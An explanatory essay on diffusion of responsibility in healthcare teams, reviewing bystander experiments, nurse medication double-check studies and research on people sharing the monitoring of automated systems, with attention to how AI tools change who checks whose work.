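# Diffusion of responsibility in healthcare teams: does AI assistance make it harder to know who checks whose work?

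## How clinical teams check work, and where AI enters

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person to feel less obliged to act when others could also act. Social psychologists described it in the 1960s, in experiments on bystanders at emergencies. Doctors and patient-safety bodies later used the idea to explain how a patient with many carers can go without a step that any one of them could have taken. It is a particular concern for hospitals because they rely on human redundancy, which means giving two or more people the same monitoring or checking task so that one catches what another misses. Redundancy protects the patient only if the second person actually checks. Software that reads scans, screens prescriptions and drafts notes is now part of many of these arrangements. It changes what needs checking and who might reasonably assume that someone else has checked it.

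### One medicine and one image

Suppose a hospital doctor orders an infusion of heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting. The doctor chooses the drug, sets the dose by the patient's weight and looks for anything that makes bleeding likely. A pharmacist then reviews the order against the patient's other medicines and recent blood results. On the ward, a nurse compares the bag with the order and the patient's wristband, and programs the pump. Because a mistake with heparin can kill, many hospitals also ask a second nurse to check the dose and the pump.

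That second check comes in two forms. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the rate without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed double-check, the first nurse tells the second nurse the rate and asks for agreement. How many errors either form catches is contested.

X-rays and scans follow a similar path. The radiographer confirms the patient's identity and the side of the body, takes the image, and judges whether it is good enough to read. A radiologist then reads it and writes a report. In a teaching hospital, a trainee may draft the report and a senior colleague sign it. Many breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers assess the same image and disagreements go to arbitration by a further reader or a panel. The report then goes back to the doctor who requested the image, who has to open it and act on it for the patient to benefit,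 though few people would call this step a check.

Details differ between countries and hospitals, but in both chains everyone knows about the others. The nurse knows that a doctor and a pharmacist have already approved the heparin, and the doctor knows that a pharmacist and a nurse will see it later.

### The places software can take

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies from January 2015 to October 2025 and grouped the human-AI arrangements into three broad modes: AI as an assistant or second reader, AI that sorts or allocates cases, and AI that proposes something for a person to verify. This section uses a finer division into five positions because the person responsible for checking has a different job in each.

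Software can advise a single clinician. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) gives the example of a "digital tumor board" for breast cancer, a neural network trained on doctors' past decisions. It scores radiation, surgery and drug treatment for a given patient and lists similar earlier cases. The doctor still sees the whole case and can disregard the score.

AI can act as a second reader. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which AI helped trainee doctors find hip fractures on X-rays, and others in which it acted as a second reader for non-radiologists looking at emergency chest X-rays. It matters a lot whether the software is added to the human readers or replaces one of them, because replacing a reader removes a duty that used to belong to a named person.

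Software used as a filter selects or orders what a person sees. One system in the review turned about an hour of a newborn's brain-wave recording into about five seconds of sound, and listeners detected the presence of seizures about as accurately as experienced specialists reading the whole trace. But someone who hears only the five seconds cannot notice what the compression lost, so somebody has to have the job of checking the filter against the unfiltered material.

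Alerts, by contrast, send cases to staff. The review includes a sepsis system, built into the electronic health record, whose evaluators counted how often an alert led to an action. An alert can reach a nurse, a doctor and a pharmacist within the same minute. If the hospital hasn't decided who should respond, each can see that two others have the alert and may leave it to them.

Finally, software can write the first draft. An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. Specialists working with AI-assisted billing codes described the output as a "rough draft" for which they kept full responsibility. The clinician is now checking work that she would once have done herself. Strong and colleagues warn that this can create hidden verification work and that checking can become passive.

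The review does not show how common each position is in practice. It found 88 studies of diagnosis and 11 of administration and documentation, but those figures reflect what researchers chose to study, which may have little to do with the AI tools hospitals use.

### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) brought New York University students one at a time into a small room, supposedly to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were all recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he grew loud and incoherent, choked, said he was going to die, and fell silent after 125 seconds. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters varied how many other people the student believed were listening and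 timed how long the student took to leave the room and get help.

| Other listeners, besides the student | Students | Reported before the voice cut off | Time to report | Chance that at least one listener reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies Darley and Latané's formula for the victim's chance of getting help to the measured shares. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, and they decide separately, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With five listeners and *P* at 31%, that is 84%. Four extra listeners had not improved the victim's chance of getting help by the end of the fit, and early on they lowered it. At 45 seconds, a lone listener had about an even chance of having helped, while the chance in the five-listener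 condition was zero. By the paper's calculations, the chance of help was high in all three conditions after the first minute.

An extra checker adds less protection if the others become less careful, and their reduced care could cancel the whole benefit.

Students who knew of other listeners said afterwards that this had made no difference to them, but the timings showed that it had. A clinician's assurance that she checks just as carefully when a colleague also checks is therefore weak evidence that she does. In one version, the other listener claimed to be a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward. All five students in that version reported the seizure by the time it ended, so there was no sign that people left the job to the better-qualified listener, but a sample of five is too small to rule this out.

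The groups were small throughout, but the main result has held up. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) summarises a 1981 meta-analysis in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, against less than 53% in groups. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) also describes a large body of studies in which the presence of others makes an individual less likely to help. The 1964 killing of Kitty Genovese in New York prompted the research. Darley and Latané took from the newspapers the story that 38 neighbours watched and did nothing, but Barleben and O'Mahony report that later investigation left it unclear whether any neighbour heard her and failed to call the police. *Bystander Effect* also describes experiments in which a shared group identity made people readier to help, which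 should make some difference in a close-knit ward team.

### From bystanders to doctors

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American charity, applied the idea to hospital safety in *Actively caring for safety* (2008), which advised on overcoming "bystander apathy" so that staff would report hazards. Two Yale doctors, Stavert and Lott, gave the better-known account in *The Bystander Effect in Medical Care* (2013). They argued that limits on trainees' working hours and increasing specialisation had involved so many professionals in each inpatient's care that the question "Who is my doctor?" no longer had a simple answer.

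Two doctors described the case of a previously healthy 32-year-old man who fell acutely ill with a new rash. Dodson (2013), in *The 'bystander effect' in crime also applies to medicine*, reports that nine specialty services and more than 40 doctors took part in his intensive care. He spent 11 days there, according to KSL's *Bystander effect leads to poor patient care*, which also quotes the two doctors as saying that he had more than 25 laboratory tests and two imaging procedures on an average day, many of them duplicates in retrospect. The lack of clear direction ended only when he deteriorated sharply and whichever doctor was on hand had to act. The patient recovered.

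East Idaho News' *Too Many Doctors Can Hurt a Patient in ‘Bystander Effect’* reports two doctors' claim that a patient got sicker because so many people cared for him. One case cannot support that claim. His disease was hard to identify, and a disease like that both draws in specialists and makes each of them hesitate, so it may explain both the number of doctors and the delay. Diffusion of responsibility also doesn't explain the duplicated tests especially well, because it predicts that people will leave things undone, whereas these doctors were ordering too much, with nobody coordinating them.

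*Simulation in the Development of Non-Technical Skills in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a recent review, warns against assuming that an effect found in untrained bystanders operates identically in professionals with defined duties. Unlike the students in the experiment, a pharmacist has a job description, and Stavert and Lott say that the effect is more likely where nobody has explicitly assigned responsibilities. The hospital cases to worry about are therefore those that job descriptions don't cover.

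### Four failures that look alike

A note from a ward at 23:00, quoted in *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, fits the pattern of diffusion of responsibility. A patient's oxygen level had dropped. The senior house officer, a junior doctor, said to call intensive care, and intensive care said to call the ear, nose and throat team. Several people could have come, but we can't tell from the note whether each felt less obliged because of the others or sincerely believed that the patient was somebody else's responsibility. *Moral disengagement in psychiatric inpatient care for individuals who engage in self-injury* points out that shared care alone isn't proof of diffusion, and that the trouble starts when a team accepts a plan and no person or group takes on the job of revisiting it.

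Social loafing is when people put less effort into a shared task than they would if they did it alone. For example, two nurses counting controlled drugs together at the end of a shift might each count a little less carefully than they would alone. Because both took part, the record looks complete, which makes loafing harder to spot than a skipped check.

Automation bias means following a machine's output when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a doctor alone on a night shift might accept the antibiotic dose that the prescribing software suggests, although the patient's kidneys are failing and the dose is too high. Automation bias can occur with one person and one machine, whereas diffusion of responsibility requires more than one possible checker, so the remedies differ. Naming a responsible person would not obviously help this doctor, who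 already knows that the prescription is hers.

Automation complacency is checking a usually reliable machine less often than its error rate warrants. For example, a pharmacist whose screening program has been right for months stops opening the charts of patients whose orders it passes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)* links complacency to manual tasks that compete with the automated one for attention, which are common in hospital pharmacies. Checking a good program less often than a bad one is sensible, so nobody can call the pharmacist complacent without some idea of how often the program fails on that hospital's patients.

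Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Under their scheme, a doctor who overlooks a drug interaction because no warning appeared would be complacent, whereas the wider definition above would class this as automation bias.

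The four can also combine. If the heparin software passes a wrong dose, the pharmacist may trust the software, and the nurse may trust both. To an outsider, these failures look like one missed error.

### Duty, accountability, liability

On a ward, "Who was responsible?" can mean at least three things. A duty to check is a task someone has before anything goes wrong. Accountability is having to explain and answer for how a task was done. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. These can fall on different parties. For example, a nurse may have had the duty to check, the ward manager may have to explain the failure to a review, and the hospital may pay. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, use a related distinction between prospective and retrospective responsibility. They object that, by default, software companies influence a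 decision while the clinician alone is held responsible for its outcome.

Bleher and Braun describe how responsibilities can overlap in a German hospital. The head physician is legally responsible for the department, and the hospital's management is responsible for staff and equipment. After a poor outcome, the treating doctor, the medical director, the hospital or all of them may have to answer. Bleher and Braun also call this a "diffusion of responsibility", but it differs from what Darley and Latané measured. It can be unclear who is liable even when everyone checked carefully, and staff can miss a check even when the law is clear about liability.

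Three questions keep these matters apart: whether anyone has been assigned the check, whether that person does it, and whether anyone can establish afterwards who missed an error that got through. A policy that requires "a second nurse" creates a task without specifying who should do it, and a hospital that installs a screening program may never write down which parts of the pharmacist's review it expects to continue. Even when a check is assigned, the person responsible can end up only signing for it. Records may not show who missed an error, because two signatures on a heparin chart don't prove that both people did the check, and a software log may show that an alert appeared on a screen but not that anyone read it.

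Research on AI in clinical teams has mostly measured how well people do a task, usually a diagnosis, with the software's help, rather than how teams check work. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 27 discussed accountability, though few tested it empirically, and 13 papers agreed that the clinician remains responsible. According to the review, accountability becomes less clear in practice when AI serves as a second reader, a triage layer or an embedded recommender, because the software shapes what clinicians notice without showing its reasons. Only six studies proposed ways to trace decisions, such as documenting when and how the AI had influenced them.

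## How well people check one another without AI

To judge whether AI weakens clinical checking, we need to know how well people check one another without it. The most useful evidence comes from studies of nurses double-checking medicines, because researchers have observed these checks on wards and in simulations with planted errors.

### What nurses did on nine wards

In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should end mandatory double-checks. She directs a centre for health-systems research at Macquarie University, and her case rests largely on two studies by her own team. In the earlier study, observers followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine, and recorded whether and how a second nurse checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared them all with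 the patients' charts. The team counted any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except departures in timing.

The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Its policy explained the procedure step by step, with a flow chart of each nurse's role, but nurses checked only 36 doses (1.0%) independently. Another 3,296 (92.5%) had a primed check, and 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none. The observers called a check primed if one nurse gave the other the details at even one step, so some of the primed checks may have been mostly independent.

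Where the check was mandatory, the reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses that were double-checked and 71 per 100 doses that were not. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio for an error was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where 1 would mean no difference. This result is consistent with no benefit, but also with a cut of about a third in the odds. Nurses may also have skipped the check on doses they thought safe, which would hide some of its benefit. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work.

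For the other 1,577 doses, such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, the hospital let nurses decide whether to ask for a second check, and they asked for one on 416. Here the double-checked doses did have fewer errors, 29 per 100 against 37, with an odds ratio of 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95). Nearly all of these checks were primed as well. One explanation is that a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, so her colleague looks hard at the right thing. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, which fits this explanation. But nurses also asked more often when they weren't multitasking, and those who stop to ask may be more careful in other ways that nobody recorded, so the study can't separate the effect of the second check from that of the nurse's own care.

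The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, and second nurses spent a total of 133 hours a day on checks.

### Paper charts and electronic charts

During the study, some nurses used paper medication charts and others used an electronic system. When a double-check was mandatory, the odds that nurses did one were lower with the electronic system (odds ratio 0.72, 0.53 to 0.98). The difference is small in practice because nearly every dose had some kind of double-check. If nurses double-checked 94% of doses with paper charts, they would double-check about 92% with the electronic system at this odds ratio.

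The researchers suggest that the problem arose because both nurses had to log on to a computer to record the check, which takes longer than signing a paper chart. For *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026) surveyed medication safety officers at English hospitals. One officer described the same problem, writing that the nursing staff could not support a mandatory second sign-off because logging in would take too long.

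This association does not prove that electronic charts cause nurses to skip checks, because nobody assigned the charts at random. The analysis allowed for the ward, the day of the week and other factors, but staffing or the newness of the system could also have differed between doses recorded on paper and electronically. Even if the system was the cause, the observers saw what nurses did, not why. Some nurses may have resented the extra login, while others may have assumed that the software had already caught any serious mistake. A hospital could fix the login with faster equipment, but a false belief about what the software checks would need a different remedy.

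### Two nurses in a simulation

In March 2026, Westbrook's team published its second study, a randomised simulation trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each of 41 two-hour sessions, a pair of nurses prepared and gave sets of medicines that contained planted errors. They checked some sets singly and others by independent double-check, in random order. The sessions included 1,160 doses and 640 chances to catch an error. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors with a single check and 77.7% with a double-check, which took about five minutes longer per set. The adjusted ratio of the double-check detection rate to the single-check rate was 1.11 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.21), so the true gain could be very small.

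Two nurses who check separately and each catch a share *p* of errors should together catch 1 − (1 − *p*)² of them, according to Darley and Latané's bystander formula. In the trial, a nurse checking alone missed 33.7% of errors, so two nurses checking independently should have caught 88.6% and missed 11.4%, but pairs missed about 22%.

The same formula shows how far two nurses' detection rates can fall before the second nurse adds nothing. Suppose that each nurse's rate falls from *p* to *q* when she works in a pair. The pair does no better than one nurse alone when 1 − (1 − *q*)² = *p*, which gives *q* = 1 − √(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.663, *q* is about 0.42, so each nurse could go from catching 66% of errors to catching 42% before an independent pair did no better than one nurse.

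That wide margin disappears if the checks aren't independent. If the second nurse just agrees with the first, the pair catches only the errors the first nurse catches, and any drop in the first nurse's care leaves the patient worse off. The same applies to two people watching one machine or two radiologists reading one mammogram.

| Nurses | One nurse, measured | Two nurses, measured | Two nurses, by the formula | Break-even rate for each nurse |
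|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 42% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% | 48% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% | 39% |

The first two columns of percentages are the trial's results, and the last two apply the formula to them. Experienced nurses came within four percentage points of the formula's prediction. Early-career nurses had a lower detection rate with two nurses checking than with one, although the difference was small enough to be chance. Checking alone, they caught more errors than their experienced colleagues, so they had less room to improve, but the formula still predicts a large improvement.

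Westbrook adds that nurses in the study overwhelmingly thought independent double-checks were unworkable on a busy ward. The 77.7% figure therefore reflects what two nurses can do when researchers make them check independently and give them the time. The Sydney observations suggest that ordinary practice is very different.

### Why two nurses miss more than the formula predicts

Part of the gap is social loafing. To measure it, the researchers compared how many errors nurses caught when they checked alone with how many they caught as the first checker in a pair. The task is much the same in both cases, except that the first checker in a pair knows a colleague will check after her. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors "when working in pairs". Together, pairs caught more errors than single nurses did, so the 10% must refer to each nurse's individual performance.

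If both nurses caught 10% fewer errors than they did alone, each would catch about 60%, and together they would catch about 84% if their misses were independent. Loafing on that scale would explain roughly 5 of the 11 percentage points between the formula's prediction and the actual result.

Early-career nurses loafed more. They caught 26% more errors alone than as first checkers. If that figure is a ratio, like the trial's other comparisons, their detection fell from 73% to about 58%. That is still above their break-even rate of 48%, so a second nurse who was equally careful and fully independent should have helped. By this rough arithmetic, the second nurse caught only about a fifth of the errors that the first had missed, which loafing by the first nurse can't explain. The second nurse may have been even less careful, or both may have been missing the same errors.

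The formula assumes that an error missed by one nurse is no harder than average for the other to catch. If two thirds of errors were easy and each nurse caught 90% of those but only 20% of the hard ones, one nurse would catch 67% of errors overall. Two equally careful nurses working separately would catch 99% of the easy errors and 36% of the hard ones, or 78% overall. These invented figures come very close to both of the trial's main results, even though they assume no loafing. The shortfall therefore doesn't prove that anyone was less careful, and the evidence for loafing has to come from the separate comparison of first checkers.

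*Independent Double Checks*, a 2019 bulletin from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, explains where the shared errors come from. If a nurse miscalculates a dose, a colleague who repeats the calculation will rarely make the same mistake. But if two drugs come in nearly identical packaging, or a label is confusing, the second nurse can be misled in the same way as the first, so independent checking helps much less with these errors.

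The bulletin also cites a simulation of chemotherapy checks in which nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with one checklist and 80% with another that specifically prompted them to compare the patient's identity. By the formula, two nurses working independently with the weaker checklist would catch only 28%, far fewer than one nurse with the better checklist.

The same experiment also simulated a second kind of error, orders that were clinically wrong for the patient. The better checklist told nurses to stop and ask whether the order made sense, but the nurses found none of these errors with either checklist. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, use this result to distinguish two kinds of work that hospitals often treat as one. In a check, someone compares information from two sources, such as a label and a prescription. In what they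 call a plausibility review, someone uses professional knowledge to decide whether the prescription is sensible. Pfeiffer and colleagues think that people find it hard to switch from one to the other on the spot, and they recommend that hospitals give each its own time or place.

Pfeiffer and colleagues also doubt that a check can ever be fully independent. A nurse can count tablets before she hears her colleague's total, but a nurse who compares a pump setting with a prescription has to read one first, and then she knows what to expect from the other. They would therefore drop the term "primed check" and describe what each procedure does to limit the effect of expectation. That is a fair criticism of the simple division between independent and primed, but it doesn't justify the ward checks in Sydney, where one nurse told the other details she could have withheld.

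### What hospital staff say goes wrong

Armitage's *Double checking medicines* (2008) used 991 drug error reports and 40 long interviews with staff at a hospital in northern England. Most interviewees talked about double-checking at length and thought it was inconsistent. The recurring explanations were deference to authority, reduction of responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

Of these, reduction of responsibility is the closest to diffusion of responsibility. A newsletter from Patient Safety Solutions describes it as the complacency of someone who feels that another person will catch any mistakes. Armitage also put social conversation during the check in this category, although chatting is a distraction that could spoil a check even by a nurse who felt fully responsible. Automatic processing happens when a check has become so habitual that people do it without thinking.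 For example, one nurse may read out the items on a list while the other agrees to them.

Deference has a different cause. A junior nurse may notice an error but say nothing because a senior colleague prepared the dose. She has checked the dose, but the patient still gets the wrong drug. It would be unfair to tell her to take more responsibility if she lacks a safe way to disagree.

We can learn from interviews which problems staff recognise, but not how many errors each problem causes. People are also bad at recognising their own diffusion of responsibility, as the students in the seizure experiment showed. The trial's measurement of loafing is stronger evidence that a second checker changes what the first one does.

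### The argument over earlier studies

Hospitals adopted double-checking long before anyone had tested it well. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and four colleagues found 13 studies in the research up to October 2018. Six reported only how often staff followed the double-checking rule. None measured harm to patients, and only three were of good quality. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double-checks reduce errors. Westbrook co-wrote the review, which means that much of the case against double-checking comes from a single research group.

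*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), one of the good-quality studies, put 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses through a simulated case with two planted errors. Of the pairs told to double-check, 33% caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% of the pairs in the single-check group. For a wrong vial, the figures were 100% and 54%. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that nurses could find the wrong vial by comparing labels, but had to know the correct dose to spot the wrong one.

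These results favor double-checking more than the 2026 trial does, but they may overstate its benefit. The formula predicts that two independent checkers would catch 17% of the dose errors and 79% of the vial errors, and the double-check group caught more of both. With so few pairs, this could be luck. Nurses may also take more care with insulin, which the double-check group gave, than with midazolam, the sedative that the single-check group gave. Within the double-check group, independent checks found both errors more often than primed checks did. The observers also saw second nurses wrongly reassure colleagues who had raised a concern, and in those cases the second check removed protection that the first had provided.

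Within weeks of Koyama's review, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded with *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which claims that all seven studies that tested the effect on errors found fewer errors with a double-check. Some of these studies support double-checking only weakly. In a study of insulin injections, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the single-check group, and people report fewer errors than a search finds. In another study, by Koyama's account, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite double-checks, compared with 16 of 23 with single checks, which is hard to read as a success for double-checking. The largest trial, of more than 129,000 doses on wards for older patients, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checks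 and 2.98 without. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* notes that even the researchers who ran that trial questioned whether so small a difference mattered clinically.

ISMP has a stronger objection to the medicines that researchers chose. More than half of the studies covered all kinds of medicines, whereas ISMP recommends double-checks only for a few especially dangerous drugs and tasks. Koyama argued that even a large cut in errors might prevent little harm, because only about 1% to 4% of medication errors injure anyone. ISMP replied that errors with the most dangerous drugs are far more likely to injure, and an average that includes vitamins and skin creams does tell us very little about heparin. But this argument shows only that a selective check could be worth having, and no good trial on real wards has yet shown that it prevents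 harm.

ISMP also overstates how much a second person catches. Its June 2019 bulletin says that independent double-checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would cut a 10% error rate to 0.5%. The 95% comes from studies of dispensing and medication orders in pharmacies, and the same bulletin lists much lower figures from other settings. In the 2026 trial, the second nurse reduced missed errors by about a third. The same reduction would lower the 10% rate in ISMP's example to about 6.6%.

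Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024), in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, studied what happened when a unit stopped requiring double-checks except for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition. Medication errors and harm to patients did not differ afterwards. According to Westbrook, the researchers followed 4,417 children over 40 months. If staff on that unit had mostly been doing primed checks, as in Sydney, the hospital dropped what was largely a formality and learned little about independent checking. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, looked for evidence outside healthcare. Halligan and colleagues say a recent review of such industries, covering chemical work and aviation, found no improvement when two people checked.

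Despite their disagreement, ISMP and Westbrook both oppose double-checking every medicine. ISMP would have each hospital choose a short list of dangerous tasks and protect the time to check them properly. Westbrook would let nurses decide when they want a colleague's help. The Sydney results for optional checks give her some support, but her proposal relies on nurses noticing when they need help, and a nurse who doesn't realize she has picked up the wrong vial won't ask. The evidence seems to favor a short mandatory list for the most dangerous drugs, with nurses free to ask for help on the rest.

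### What the second signature means

No one can tell whether a nurse did a required check unless the hospital has defined it. Halligan and colleagues read the medicines policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run National Health Service hospitals. Every policy required a double-check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, where a second person also guards against theft. Sixty-three per cent required the check to be independent, but only 26% gave further detail on how to do it or why independence matters. Of the 48 medication safety officers who answered the survey, 4% thought that practice always followed policy. The most common answer, given by a third of them, was "some of the time".

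Staff in one hospital can disagree about what a signature covers. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes an English trust where the policy was meant to have the second clinician confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings. Nurses there thought the second signature confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. A second nurse could therefore sign in good faith for an infusion running at ten times the right rate. The hospital would have a record of two people approving it, though neither nurse would have thought the second was responsible for the pump.

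People also leave out much of a check they believe they are doing. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of opioid administration, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the item completed most often.

Researchers, like hospitals, often overlook how a check was done. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses follow or skip the rule in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, and warn that researchers frequently count a check as done when someone has documented it. The obstacles they found were mostly practical: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and no second nurse to ask. Reminders, training and barcode-based audits raised compliance in some studies, but an audit that counts signatures treats a quick co-signature the same as a careful check. Armitage similarly found that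 mistakes in his error reports had got through despite double-checks, yet the follow-up did not appear to examine how staff had done the checking.

Halligan and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt reassured by a colleague's check because it lightened their burden of responsibility, and they suggest that this may help nurses' wellbeing. The same relief could explain why the first nurse looks less carefully.

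Adding checkers does not ensure that anyone checks the right thing. ISMP describes a cancer patient whose body surface area determines the dose of chemotherapy. The prescriber calculates it, the electronic record recalculates it, a nurse practitioner confirms it and several pharmacists check it again. A hospital reviewing these checks might find that nobody was checking whether the patient was due that drug on that day of the treatment cycle.

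## What happens when people share the monitoring of a machine

When a pharmacist and a nurse rely on the same prescribing software, the software does the work that both are supposed to check. Because it is usually right, either can skip the check without visible consequence, and each knows the other may be checking. Psychologists have studied this arrangement mostly outside medicine, in simulated cockpits and control rooms, where they can choose when the machine fails and record how people respond.

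### Two-person crews

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether a second crew member protects against automation bias. Forty-eight students flew a simulated aircraft alone, and another 96 flew it in pairs. An automated aid announced when a gauge or a point on the map needed a response. The instructors warned everyone that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges and map never did. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Both students in a pair had to watch the instruments, but one also flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons while the other did multiplication problems.

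On average, crews overlooked 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either figure. Students who had learned about these two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they didn't overlook significantly fewer events. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" on the screen had a measurable effect.

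It isn't clear why the second person was no help. The co-pilot may have been too busy with arithmetic, left the watching to the pilot, or seen a problem and not spoken up in time. The researchers didn't record how closely each person monitored the instruments. A companion study at NASA found the same errors among pilots flying in pairs, but it had no lone pilots for comparison.

### The Berlin control room

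Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin filled this gap with a task that logs every click (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016, *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*). The participant runs part of an imaginary chemical plant from a single screen. In one corner, she calculates how much of each chemical to order, with ten seconds for each sum. In another, she opens and closes valves in a fixed sequence to change the coolant. In a third, an automatic system goes through the reaction chambers one after another, displaying a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it is about to take.

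She can ignore the chamber, which disappears after five seconds, or click to see the raw readings. Two readings define each diagnosis, so she has to open both to check it fully. Each click gives her three more seconds. If the readings contradict the diagnosis, she switches the chamber to manual control. Checking takes time and attention away from her other two jobs, so she has a reason to skip it.

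According to Cymek and colleagues, Domeinski and colleagues (2007) used a task of this kind to compare people who believed they were working alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system. Those with a crewmate checked less and were more likely to miss the system's failures. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel found the same in 2013. But neither team compared a pair's combined work with one person's. People working alone had checked so thoroughly that a pair could have done little better.

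The 2016 experiment made that comparison with 36 participants, all but one of them students, who each saw 144 chambers in about 48 minutes. Some worked alone. The rest each met a partner, then worked next to them behind a partition and were not allowed to talk. The experimenters told the pairs that only the team's result would count. If one partner caught an error, the other would get no alert, but both would get the credit. The automatic system never failed, because the researchers wanted people to trust it as operators trust real systems. The experiment therefore measured how often people checked, not how many errors they caught.

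| Who was checking | Chambers fully checked, of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both partners together | 125.00 | 87% |
| Two people, if each had checked as much as a person alone | 137 | 95% |

The last row is calculated with the formula for two independent checkers, and the other rows are the experiment's results. People with a partner did 25% fewer full checks. A pair covered more chambers than one person, but the difference was not statistically significant.

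According to the paper's abstract, loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. A pair left 19 chambers unchecked, compared with 32 for one person. That would be a worthwhile improvement if it were real, but the experiment was too small to tell. It had only nine pairs, assuming the two groups were equal in size.

More worryingly, most of the pairs' advantage disappeared over time. Pairs clearly did better than people working alone for the first two blocks of trials, or about eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked a little more as they got used to the task, while people with partners checked a little less.

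Both groups monitored the same system with the same perfect record, so trust in the machine can't explain why people with partners checked less. They knew they shared the job, and were much less likely than people working alone to agree that they were solely responsible for it. Yet they reported about as much motivation and felt just as liable for the result. Like the students in the seizure experiment, they gave no sign of noticing a change in themselves.

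Laziness seems too harsh a description, because two partners together did about 169 full checks, more than enough to cover all 144 chambers once. But they couldn't agree on who would check which chambers, so they checked about 44 twice and left 19 unchecked. Compared with one person, a pair did about 50% more checking but covered only 11% more chambers. If they had divided the chambers between them, they could have covered every one, although nobody would then have caught a partner's mistake.

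### Individual feedback

Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, tested a remedy in two further experiments. Some participants monitored the automation alone. Others shared the monitoring and understood that only the team's performance would count. A third group also shared it but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards.

Participants who expected only a team result checked less than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Two of them together did no better than one person working alone. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so two of them together did outperform one person. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so they checked more because they expected it, not because it had taught them to check better.

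This fits earlier research on loafing, which *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises. People loaf more when nobody can identify their contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a colleague performs well, and when their own work duplicates someone else's. A hospital can make each person's contribution visible, but it can't do much about the last two conditions when the point is to have two competent people check the same thing.

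Useful feedback would tell each person which of the software's errors she caught and which she missed. A second signature doesn't provide this. To give such feedback, the hospital has to know about errors that nobody noticed at the time, and one way to do so would be to plant errors in a training system. Counting how many records each person opened would be easier, but staff could raise that number without checking more carefully.

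A related measure worked less well with professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make them accountable for how they used automation in a flight simulator, and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the experimenters hadn't produced that feeling, and it may be more common among careful pilots. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Berlin result, in which individual feedback brought people who shared a job back to the level of people working alone. Such feedback may do little for someone who has nobody to leave the job to.

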